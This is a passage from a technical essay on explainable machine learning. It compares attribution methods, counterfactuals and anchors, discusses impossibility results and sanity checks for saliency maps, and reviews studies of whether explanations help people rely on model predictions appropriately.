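For the blood tests, the attributions 1/2 and 1/2 add up to the difference between 1 and 0, and 1/8 and 1/8 add up to the difference between 1 and 3/4. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of each attribution a meaning. Each number is a share of an actual change in the output, and the shares add up to the whole change. This matters most when people use the score itself and not just the winning class, as when a model sets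 an insurance premium.

An attribution method is linear if, for a model that is a weighted sum of two others, it gives each feature the same weighted sum of its attributions in those two models. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) mentions the case of several models that vote, where one would expect the explanation of the joint result to combine the separate explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues use a related definition, which requires that if a model adds up one term per feature, the attribution to each feature depends only on its own term. SHAP meets this condition when it uses random filling.

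Together, completeness and linearity determine the explanation for every additive model of this kind. Suppose we remove the pneumonia model's ten terms for pairs of features and explain its total of points. Any complete and linear method must then give asthma the patient's points for asthma minus the average points for asthma among the baseline patients. A doctor looking at the asthma curve would give much the same answer. It was natural to trust methods that gave the obvious answer wherever there was one and also worked for models nobody could read.

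Lundberg and Lee supported their approach with a theorem that only Shapley values meet three conditions: completeness, zero for absent features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group, its attribution must not fall. But the theorem assumes a definition of "absent", and it covers only inputs in which each feature is either wholly present or wholly absent, whereas Integrated Gradients also uses the values in between.

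When features interact, the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the case to be explained. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one at every point along the line from the baseline to that case. Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each, because neither number can raise the output while the other is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". Completeness and linearity don't cover how the output would change if a feature changed, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions can be badly misleading about this.

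### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations, like the one about another $200 of income for the loan applicant, describe such a change directly. To find one, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use a program that searches for an input *x′* that is close to the real input *x* but has the desired output *y′*:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

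The first term is large when the output is far from the target, and the second is large when *x′* is far from *x*. The program finds the best *x′* for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target.

The search's result depends on how the distance *d* is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the network predicted a better than average result. They then searched for the smallest change that would have led it to predict an average one. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned an exam score of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Grade averages vary far less than exam scores, so a five-point change is tiny for an exam score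 but enormous for a grade average. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide the change in each feature by how much people typically differ on it, then add up the results. This distance also tends to produce changes to only a few features. With it, the search lowered the student's exam score to 32.4 and left the grade average unchanged.

For another student, recorded as black in the data, the counterfactual was a higher exam score and a change of race to white. This is evidence that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race, because it describes only one way to alter the output, and race may still matter in others.

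For the patient with two positive tests, changing one result doesn't change the model's output, so the counterfactual is a patient with two negative tests. This is the only input with the other output, but larger models usually have many. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strong counterfactuals, which are the nearest inputs with a different output, from weak ones, which have a different output but need not be the nearest. Search programs can't always guarantee a strong one. A program that misses the nearest input may correctly tell the loan applicant that another $200 would have been enough, even though another $100 would also have been enough.

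### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is enough, or almost enough, to determine the model's output. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the method to address a weakness of LIME. When a model rated the review "This movie is not bad" as favourable, LIME gave the word "not" a positive influence. A reader might then expect "not" to make other reviews more favourable, but in "not good" it does the opposite. The anchor for "This movie is not bad" is the presence of both "not" and "bad". The model will almost certainly rate a sentence containing both words as favourable, and the rule doesn't apply to other sentences.

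Two numbers describe an anchor *A*. Its precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule for which the model gives the same output as for the original. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[A(z)\big]$$

*D* is the procedure that generates altered inputs, and *A*(*z*) is 1 if *z* satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. The method looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. The basic search starts with an empty rule, which every input satisfies, and repeatedly adds the condition that seems to raise precision most. It stops once it has drawn enough samples to conclude with high confidence that the rule reaches the threshold.

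If the four combinations of blood tests are equally likely, the empty rule has a precision of 3/4. Adding the condition "A is positive" raises the precision to 1 and gives a coverage of 1/2. Günther and colleagues call such a rule a perfect anchor. The condition "B is positive" gives the same precision and coverage. Requiring both tests to be positive also gives a perfect anchor, but needlessly reduces the coverage to 1/4.

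An anchor can show that a model gave a correct answer for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about pictures. When they asked which animal a picture featured, it correctly answered "dog", but the anchor was only the word "What" in the question. The system also answered "dog" when they asked what toenail was paired in the flowchart.

A precision of 95% refers to the altered inputs that the program generates, which may look nothing like real ones. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some patches and covered the rest with another picture, which they admit is quite unrealistic.

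### Several correct answers about one patient

All the results for the patient with two positive tests are correct, but they answer different questions:

| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one test at a time | 0 for each test | Would the output change if only this test were negative? |
| Gradient | 0 for each test | Would the output change if this value were slightly different? |
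| LIME, weight halved per removal | 1/3 for each test | In a weighted sum that best fits similar cases, how much does this test add? |
| Shapley values, all-negative baseline | 1/2 for each test | How much does this test add on average, over all orders of switching the tests to positive? |
| Integrated Gradients, all-negative baseline | 1/2 for each test | How much does this test add if both values rise together? |
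| Counterfactual | Both tests negative | What is the smallest change that would alter the output? |
| Anchor | A positive | What is enough to keep the output the same? |

A doctor who suspects that the laboratory mixed up test A needs the first row, which shows that the referral would stand without that test. The anchor is more useful to someone who wants to predict what the model will do with the next patient. People make mistakes when they use the answer to one of these questions to answer another. A doctor who sees 1/2 beside each test may think that one negative result would have halved the output, when it would have changed nothing. If she sees only the zeros, she may think that the model ignores both tests.

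Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that many explanation methods lack a clear interpretation. They make an exception for counterfactuals and anchors, since it is clear which questions these can and can't answer. Feature attributions are supposed to show which features were "important", but different methods give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. The blood tests support this. Still, it seems too strong to say that attributions have no clear interpretation, because a Shapley value has an exact meaning once we fix the baseline and the way of filling in missing values. But it is an average over all the orders in which features could be added, and hardly anyone with a decision to make wants to know that.

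### Explanations of a network's inner parts

One model might check test A first and check B only if A is negative. Another might count the positive tests and output 1 if there is at least one. The two models always give the same output, so with the same settings every method in the table would explain them identically. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and consider it a virtue, because credit for an output should not depend on details of the program. But it also means these methods can't show which procedure a model follows.

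Researchers can examine the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Some look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts a person would recognise. Others try to trace circuits, the steps by which such patterns produce one another and finally the output. In 2025, *Circuit Tracing* introduced a way to do this for language models, which are networks that predict the next word of a text. The method replaces parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret and are trained to imitate the originals, then traces the computation through the replacement. Because the replacement is only an approximation, the resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original network, which researchers have to test by changing that network's internal numbers.

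*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The diagram suggested that the model had first arrived at "Texas" and then at its capital. To test this, the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had memorised "Austin" as the response to "Dallas" would also have given the original answer.

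## How much do these explanations reveal about the model?

Suppose the hospital has a second model that refers a patient only if both blood tests are positive. For the patient with two positive tests, it gives the same output as the first model, which requires only one positive test. The Shapley values are also the same. Starting from the all-negative baseline, the first test to turn positive adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each gets 1/2 on average. Integrated Gradients also gives 1/2 to each if we write the second model as A × B. But if the positive result on test A was a laboratory error, the first model would still refer the patient after the correction and the second would not. A doctor who sees only the output and the attributions can't tell which model produced them.

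The attributions rule out some models, such as one that uses only test A, which would give A the full attribution of 1. But they aren't enough to answer the doctor's question. And with two yes-or-no tests there are only a few possible models, whereas a neural network could compute a vast number of different functions.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a statistical test. A user wants to know whether a model has some property near a particular input, such as whether the output rises when the applicant's income rises slightly. She sees the attributions φ but not the model, and applies some rule *h* that turns them into a "yes" or a "no". The rule's sensitivity is its chance of saying "yes" when the model has the property, and its specificity is its chance of saying "no" when the model lacks it. Since the user doesn't know which model she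 faces, both numbers refer to the worst case among the models she considers possible:

$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \text{ has it}} \Pr\big[h(\phi(f,x)) = \text{yes}\big], \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \text{ lacks it}} \Pr\big[h(\phi(f,x)) = \text{no}\big]$$

A perfect rule would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the attributions and says "yes" with probability *p* has a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. The theorem is that if the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are, and the class of possible models is moderately rich, no rule can have a sum above 1, so in the worst case the user can do no better than guessing.

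An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the baseline consists of the points −1 and 1, weighted equally, and the input is 0. One function connects the points (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0.1, 1.1) and (1, 0) with straight lines. The other is its mirror image, connecting (−1, 0), (−0.1, 1.1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both functions equal 1 at the input and 0 at both baseline points, so by completeness the attribution is 1 − 0 = 1 for both. But at 0 the first function is rising and the second is falling. A rule that infers the direction from the attribution alone must treat both functions the same way, so its probability of being right about the first equals its probability of being wrong about the second.

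We also can't tell from the sign of the attribution whether the function is rising or falling at 0. If we keep the first function unchanged near 0 but bend its ends up so that it equals 3 at −1 and at 1, its attribution becomes 1 − 3 = −2, although the function is still rising at 0.

With several features, completeness fixes only the total of the attributions, and linearity determines each feature's share. In an additive model, each feature gets its own term minus the term's baseline average, as asthma did in the pneumonia model. If the first function is the term for income and we replace it with the second, none of the attributions change, but the effect of a small rise in income reverses.

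The argument works only if the class of models contains both functions. This condition is easy to meet because common kinds of neural network can compute any function made of straight pieces. The baseline must also include points outside the immediate surroundings of the input. If all the baseline points were very close to 0, the attribution would measure a local change and the argument would fail.

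Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for simple polynomials, the sign of the attribution can be wrong at least a quarter of the time. This worst-case result doesn't show how the methods perform on models that people actually train, but the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, comparing conclusions drawn from attributions with the network's actual behaviour. Judged by their rates of correct and false alarms, the complete and linear methods often performed close to guessing. The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem because they cover only certain networks and questions, but they make it hard to dismiss the theorem as relevant only to contrived functions.

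### Informative explanations

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, anchors or counterfactuals, because these are not complete attributions. Günther and colleagues study them together with SHAP and ask more generally whether the user learns anything from the explanation about the model's other predictions that she could not have known from this prediction alone.

Their definition starts from the user's background knowledge, which they represent as a class *F* of functions that the model might be. Once she sees the prediction for the input *x*<sub>0</sub>, she can discard every function that gives a different one. Once she also sees the explanation *E*, she can discard those that would have come with a different explanation:

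$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in F_{\text{predict}} : E(g,x_0) = E(f,x_0)\}$$

Now draw a random sample *S* of other inputs, and list every combination of outputs that the functions in each set could give on it. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that the second list is shorter than the first:

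$$\Pr_S\big(F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

This is a low bar, because an explanation passes if it restricts the model's outputs in even a tiny region around the input, as long as new cases sometimes fall there. An explanation that merely repeats the output fails, although it is perfectly faithful. The gradient of a small decision tree also fails. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so the gradient is almost always zero. The user can infer from the zero that the tree does not jump exactly at this patient, which is new information but doesn't help with any other patient.

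Whether the popular methods pass depends on what the user already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | that the gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate, or that the polynomial's degree and coefficients are bounded |
| SHAP with random filling | any decision tree, or any sum of one-feature trees | that the model is a single tree of limited depth |
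| Anchor with precision below 100% | any decision tree | that the tree has limited depth |
| Counterfactual that need not be the nearest | any decision tree, any continuous function, or any differentiable function | that the tree has limited depth, or that the score changes at a limited rate, if she is also told the counterfactual's score |

The proofs for the middle column follow the same pattern. They start with any outputs that the user thought possible on the sample before she saw the explanation, and show that a rich enough class contains a function that gives exactly those outputs and also produces the explanation she received. For gradients, it is enough to bend the function in a tiny neighbourhood of the patient that contains no sample points. Even a straight line with invisibly small ripples has this problem, because the ripples can point the gradient in any direction.

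The result for sums of one-feature trees is more surprising, because these models are additive and SHAP gives the obvious answer for additive models. But that answer describes each term only at a single point. If the term for age can jump anywhere, a patient one day older may get a completely different value.

The restrictions in the last column prevent such jumps. Suppose a score rises at a rate of 1 with some feature, and the user knows that this rate changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. She can then be sure that the score keeps rising for at least another 0.2 units. A limit on the gradient alone would not guarantee this, since a function with gentle slopes can still switch between rising and falling arbitrarily often. Such a limit is enough for counterfactuals, though. Suppose a positive score means approval and a counterfactual has a score of −0.4. If the score changes by at most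 2 per unit of distance, every input within 0.2 of the counterfactual is also refused.

For trees, the limit on depth comes from a counting argument. In a tree of depth *K*, each input goes through at most *K* yes-or-no tests, so the tree has at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> different outputs. Matching an explanation restricts how the tree can assign those outputs.

Two kinds of explanation are informative even without such limits. A perfect anchor guarantees that the model predicts the same class for a whole box of inputs, and the nearest counterfactual guarantees the same class for every input closer than the counterfactual. In practice, the usual sampling and search programs can't guarantee that an anchor is perfect or that a counterfactual is the nearest.

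Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of uninformative explanations is still uninformative for the same classes of model, provided that anchors don't overlap. Yet a developer who has looked at a thousand explanations usually feels that she knows the model better. The definition of "informative" may be too strict here, since it counts only functions that the user can exclude with certainty. If she thinks that models whose outputs jump wildly are improbable, a thousand similar gradients may reasonably change her expectations. But her confidence would then come from an assumption about what trained models are usually like, and she would need separate evidence for that. The paper leaves this kind of probabilistic learning to future work.

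### Networks with random weights

Testing explanations by experiment is difficult because nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its explanations changed. The explanations they tested were saliency maps, which are pictures that mark the pixels a prediction supposedly depended on.

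One test replaced the network's trained numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. It used the Inception image classifier and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. Gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which marks regions using gradients from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when every layer was random. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

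In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, just as it had for a network trained on the correct labels.

The ranking of pixels by their Integrated Gradients attributions lost all correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the researchers had randomised the network's top layers. But a person looking at the map could still make out the bird in the photograph after they had randomised many more layers. The method multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph remains visible in the map regardless of what the network computes. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake a randomised network's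 map for a good explanation.

Later tests partly confirmed these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified produces different maps when the weights are randomized. This fits the failure of guided backpropagation, which modifies them. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images and the task. In pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, almost any map will highlight the bird, so the original test may have been too hard on the method.

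Developers of new methods still use the 2018 test as a routine check, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The test is useful for rejecting methods whose explanations don't depend on the model, but a method that passes may still fail to answer the user's question. For example, Shapley values depend on what a model computes, yet they are the same for the hospital's two models.

### Cues that nobody knew about

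A main reason to explain a model is to find out whether it relies on a spurious cue, like the snow behind the wolves. In the well-known successes, though, the researchers had often planted the cue or already suspected it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations when the user does not know what to look for.

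The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every image of one class. To test whether a network had learned to use the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for each of the three cues.

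They then compared saliency maps on a scale of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. When the faulty bone-age networks were given images with the tag, three methods, including Integrated Gradients, produced maps that scored 0.65 to 0.67 for similarity to a map marking only the tag. These networks did rely on the tag, so the methods did fairly well. But when the researchers gave tagged images to normal networks, which ignored the tag, the same methods still scored 0.46 to 0.56. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not safely conclude that the network was using it. For the blurred background, no method worked reliably even when the user knew about the cue.

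The problem is harder for an engineer who has only images without the cue. On these images, the three methods' maps for faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert her. These scores alone don't support that conclusion, because on the researchers' own scale they mean the maps look quite different. A better reason is that she has only one network, so she can't compare its map with another, and a tag that isn't in the image can't show up on the map.

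*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged the finding a few months later. It introduced a different score that can be compared across all types of explanation, and concluded that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. The two results are compatible if explanations of faulty models contain traces of the fault that a measurement can detect but a person looking at one model can't.

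Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who did not know about possible cues, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of the three types tested. Among those who had been warned about the cues, only concept activation brought the median down to 2. This method measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user specifies in advance, so it can find only cues that someone has thought to look for.

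### Disagreement between methods

Many people run several explanation methods and check whether the results match. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when two methods picked different top features, ordered them differently, or gave the same feature opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since different methods use different scales.

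The researchers then measured how often this happens by applying LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on two tabular datasets, a collection of news sentences and a collection of photographs. For the news sentences, they compared the 11 highest-ranked words from each pair of methods. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. For the photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which ranked patches, had a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

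On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad and disagreed with Integrated Gradients. One would expect this if the methods measure different things, since the first two concern small changes to the input and the third compares it with a baseline. A disagreement therefore doesn't show that either method is wrong, but someone has to decide which measurement matters, and few users did. In a second study with example explanations from a model of reoffending risk, 86% of the responses about how to handle a disagreement amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or to not knowing what to do.

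*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training the model so that the methods agree more, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation answers the user's question. For example, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly about both of the hospital's models, but the doctor can't learn from either what would happen if test A were negative.

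Explanations can also change when developers retrain the model. If two features are strongly correlated, such as an applicant's income and her ratio of debt to income, the trained model may rely on either of them, more or less by chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examined overall rankings of features by SHAP, which combine the attributions from many cases. In 68% of 77 public datasets, some of these rankings were unstable under retraining. Averaging over at least 25 separately trained models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, but features that the data can't separate were then reported as tied. The paper stresses that SHAP computes the right values for each model, so the instability is a problem for someone who wants to learn which feature matters in the world. A person refused a loan by one particular model needs the explanation of that model,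 and averaging in 24 others would make it less faithful.

### Checking explanations from outside

The explanations discussed so far were what their methods actually produced. An outsider may not be able to assume this, for instance when the provider has an interest in a favourable explanation. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many cases an auditor would need in order to check explanations without access to the model, seeing only a set of inputs with their outputs and explanations.

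They describe an explanation as a region around the input together with a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside it. An anchor has this form, and they argue that gradients and LIME implicitly do too. SHAP does not, so their results don't apply to it. The auditor can test an explanation by looking at other cases in its region and counting how often the rule gets the model's output wrong. If the smallest regions contain a share λ of all cases, the number of cases she needs is roughly proportional to 1/λ. With fewer cases, any auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of a seriously wrong estimate on certain models and explanations.

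For inputs with many features, λ can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three spheres of slightly different sizes around the same centre, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two to the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation made up of a ball and a straight boundary is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of all cases, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

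The example is artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that image explanations are just as narrow in practice, because a map drawn for one photograph applies to almost no other natural photograph. An audit can succeed, though, when there are only a few features and the anchors are wide. Otherwise, they think the auditor must have more access to the model. Even then, matching the model within a region is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation that matches can still mislead in other ways.

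### What the negative results leave standing

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should settle on a concrete question before choosing a method. This removes much of the problem of methods disagreeing. If the doctor wants to know whether the referral depends on test A, she can ignore every method that measures something else. But it doesn't help an engineer looking for a cue she hasn't thought of, because none of these methods answers the question "Is anything wrong with this model?"

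Once the question is definite, one can often skip the explanation and run the model. Four runs are enough to learn everything about each of the hospital's models. Adebayo's team also used direct queries to sort faulty networks from normal ones, adding the tag and counting how often the answer changed. This check was more reliable than the saliency maps, so they could use it to grade the maps. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated evaluation can answer the kinds of question for which complete and linear attributions may fail, and in their experiments it could outperform more complicated methods. Their guarantee requires about 20,000 evaluations for ten features, only four times as many as LIME used for a single explanation. But the number grows exponentially with the number of features, so for a photograph one can test a particular tag or patch but not every combination of pixels. Direct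 queries also require access to the model, which a patient or a loan applicant rarely has.

Another way to make explanations informative, in the sense of Günther and colleagues, is to restrict the model. They point to work on networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, and to evidence that such networks have clearer gradients. The restriction has to be tight, and the user has to know about it. Every actual decision tree has a finite depth, but a user who doesn't know that depth is no better off than if it were unlimited. A generous limit doesn't help her much either. A tree of depth 20 can have about a million different outputs, so ruling out a few of them will hardly matter to her.

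Much of the benefit may also come from the limit on how fast the model's score can change, rather than from the explanation. If a patient's score is 0.6, the class changes at 0, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then no input within 0.3 of hers can get a different class, and she can work this out without any explanation. A developer willing to restrict the model severely might instead choose one that people can read directly.

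The remaining reply is to use explanations to find errors and never to certify that there are none. Günther and colleagues accept them as a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. Explanations have exposed real faults, such as the networks' reliance on side markers in chest X-rays. The high rate of false alarms in the 2022 tests limits even this use, so a suspicious map should be the start of an investigation. If a map marks the hospital tag, the engineer can cover the tag and run the network again. If the answer changes on many images, she has found a fault, whether or not the map was faithful. If no map marks anything suspicious, she has learned very little, because the network may rely on a blur that maps don't show or a tag that none of her images contain.

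## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on a model?

A doctor seeing a patient usually can't investigate a suspicious explanation by altering the input and rerunning the model, as an engineer would. She has to decide whether to go along with the model based on its prediction, her own opinion and perhaps an explanation. An unfaithful explanation, such as the highlighted punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, might help her decide, and a faithful one might not. Only experiments on people can settle whether explanations help, and researchers have now run many.

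### Appropriate reliance

Reliance on a model is appropriate if the user accepts its correct predictions and rejects its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Many experiments report only the accuracy of people's final decisions, which may not reveal either problem. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. One doctor accepts every diagnosis. Another accepts 68 of the 80 correct diagnoses and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Both are right about 80 patients, but only the second doctor catches any errors. If the hospital switched to a model that was right half the time, and each doctor kept accepting correct and wrong diagnoses at the same rates, the first would be right about 50 patients in 100 and the second about 72 or 73.

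Accuracy is even less informative if the model never makes a mistake during the experiment, because anything that makes people follow its advice more often will also make them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with more direct measures. About half of these used a pair of measures that leave out the cases in which the person and the model agreed from the start, because agreement shows nothing about whether the person can tell good advice from bad:

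$$\text{reliance on AI} = \frac{\text{cases where she switched to the model's correct answer}}{\text{cases where she was wrong at first and the model was right}}$$

$$\text{reliance on self} = \frac{\text{cases where she kept her correct answer}}{\text{cases where she was right at first and the model was wrong}}$$

To calculate these, researchers have to ask for the person's answer before showing the prediction, and 20 of the 22 experiments did so. But 20 of the 22 also recruited mostly lay people, often for tasks they would never do at work.

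Stated trust is a worse measure than accuracy of whether explanations help. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Differences in explainability would then account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show that people trusted the right predictions.

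*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 reported an increase. Only six directly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of these had good results, two had bad results, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two with bad results, clinicians went along with 86% of deliberately wrong predictions. About two-thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer.

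### The gain from the explanation itself

To find out what an explanation adds, one has to compare explained predictions with unexplained ones. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate without a model, 87.7% accurate with its predictions alone, and 88.5% accurate with explained predictions. Ud Din and colleagues count this study as a success, but the 0.8-point difference between explained and unexplained predictions could easily be chance.

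Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made both comparisons for 27 articles on classification tasks. The comparison with no aid covered 4,589 participants, and the comparison with predictions alone covered 7,706. Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference:

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{explained}} - \bar{a}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

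The numerator is the difference between the two groups' average accuracy, and *s* is the standard deviation of accuracy among participants. The pooled effect of showing people predictions with explanations was 0.52 compared with no aid (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76) and 0.09 compared with predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy follows a bell curve, an average person who sees both predictions and explanations does better than about 70% of people with no aid, but better than only about 54% of people who see predictions alone.

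Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for instance whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups and whether they left participants out of the analysis. The effect of explained predictions compared with unexplained ones was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07 and its interval included zero. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly.

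This is good evidence that explanations, as researchers have usually tested them, add little to accuracy on average, but it is weaker evidence about reliance. An effect near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations led them to accept more correct predictions and more wrong ones, and the gains and losses cancelled.

### More acceptance and more confidence

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found signs of such cancelling. They asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, predicted the answers and was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive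 or extremely persuasive style.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups. But people followed the predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation than when they came with none. Acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of correct ones. The researchers had not planned to analyse correct and wrong predictions separately, so this result needs repeating. The extremely persuasive explanations were no better at getting people to follow the predictions, perhaps because participants found them overdone.

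Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of a prediction and its explanation separately within the same decision. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students first answered alone, could revise their answer after seeing the model's, and could revise it again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a few lines of written reasoning. Seeing the prediction raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

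With so few students, the experiment could have missed a small gain. But a second experiment, with 100 students and similar puzzles, also found no significant difference in accuracy between explained and unexplained predictions. This time the model was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. On those puzzles, students who read written reasoning rejected the wrong answer and found the right one only 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the model's probability for each option. Each group had only 20 students, so even this gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

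### Experiments with clinicians

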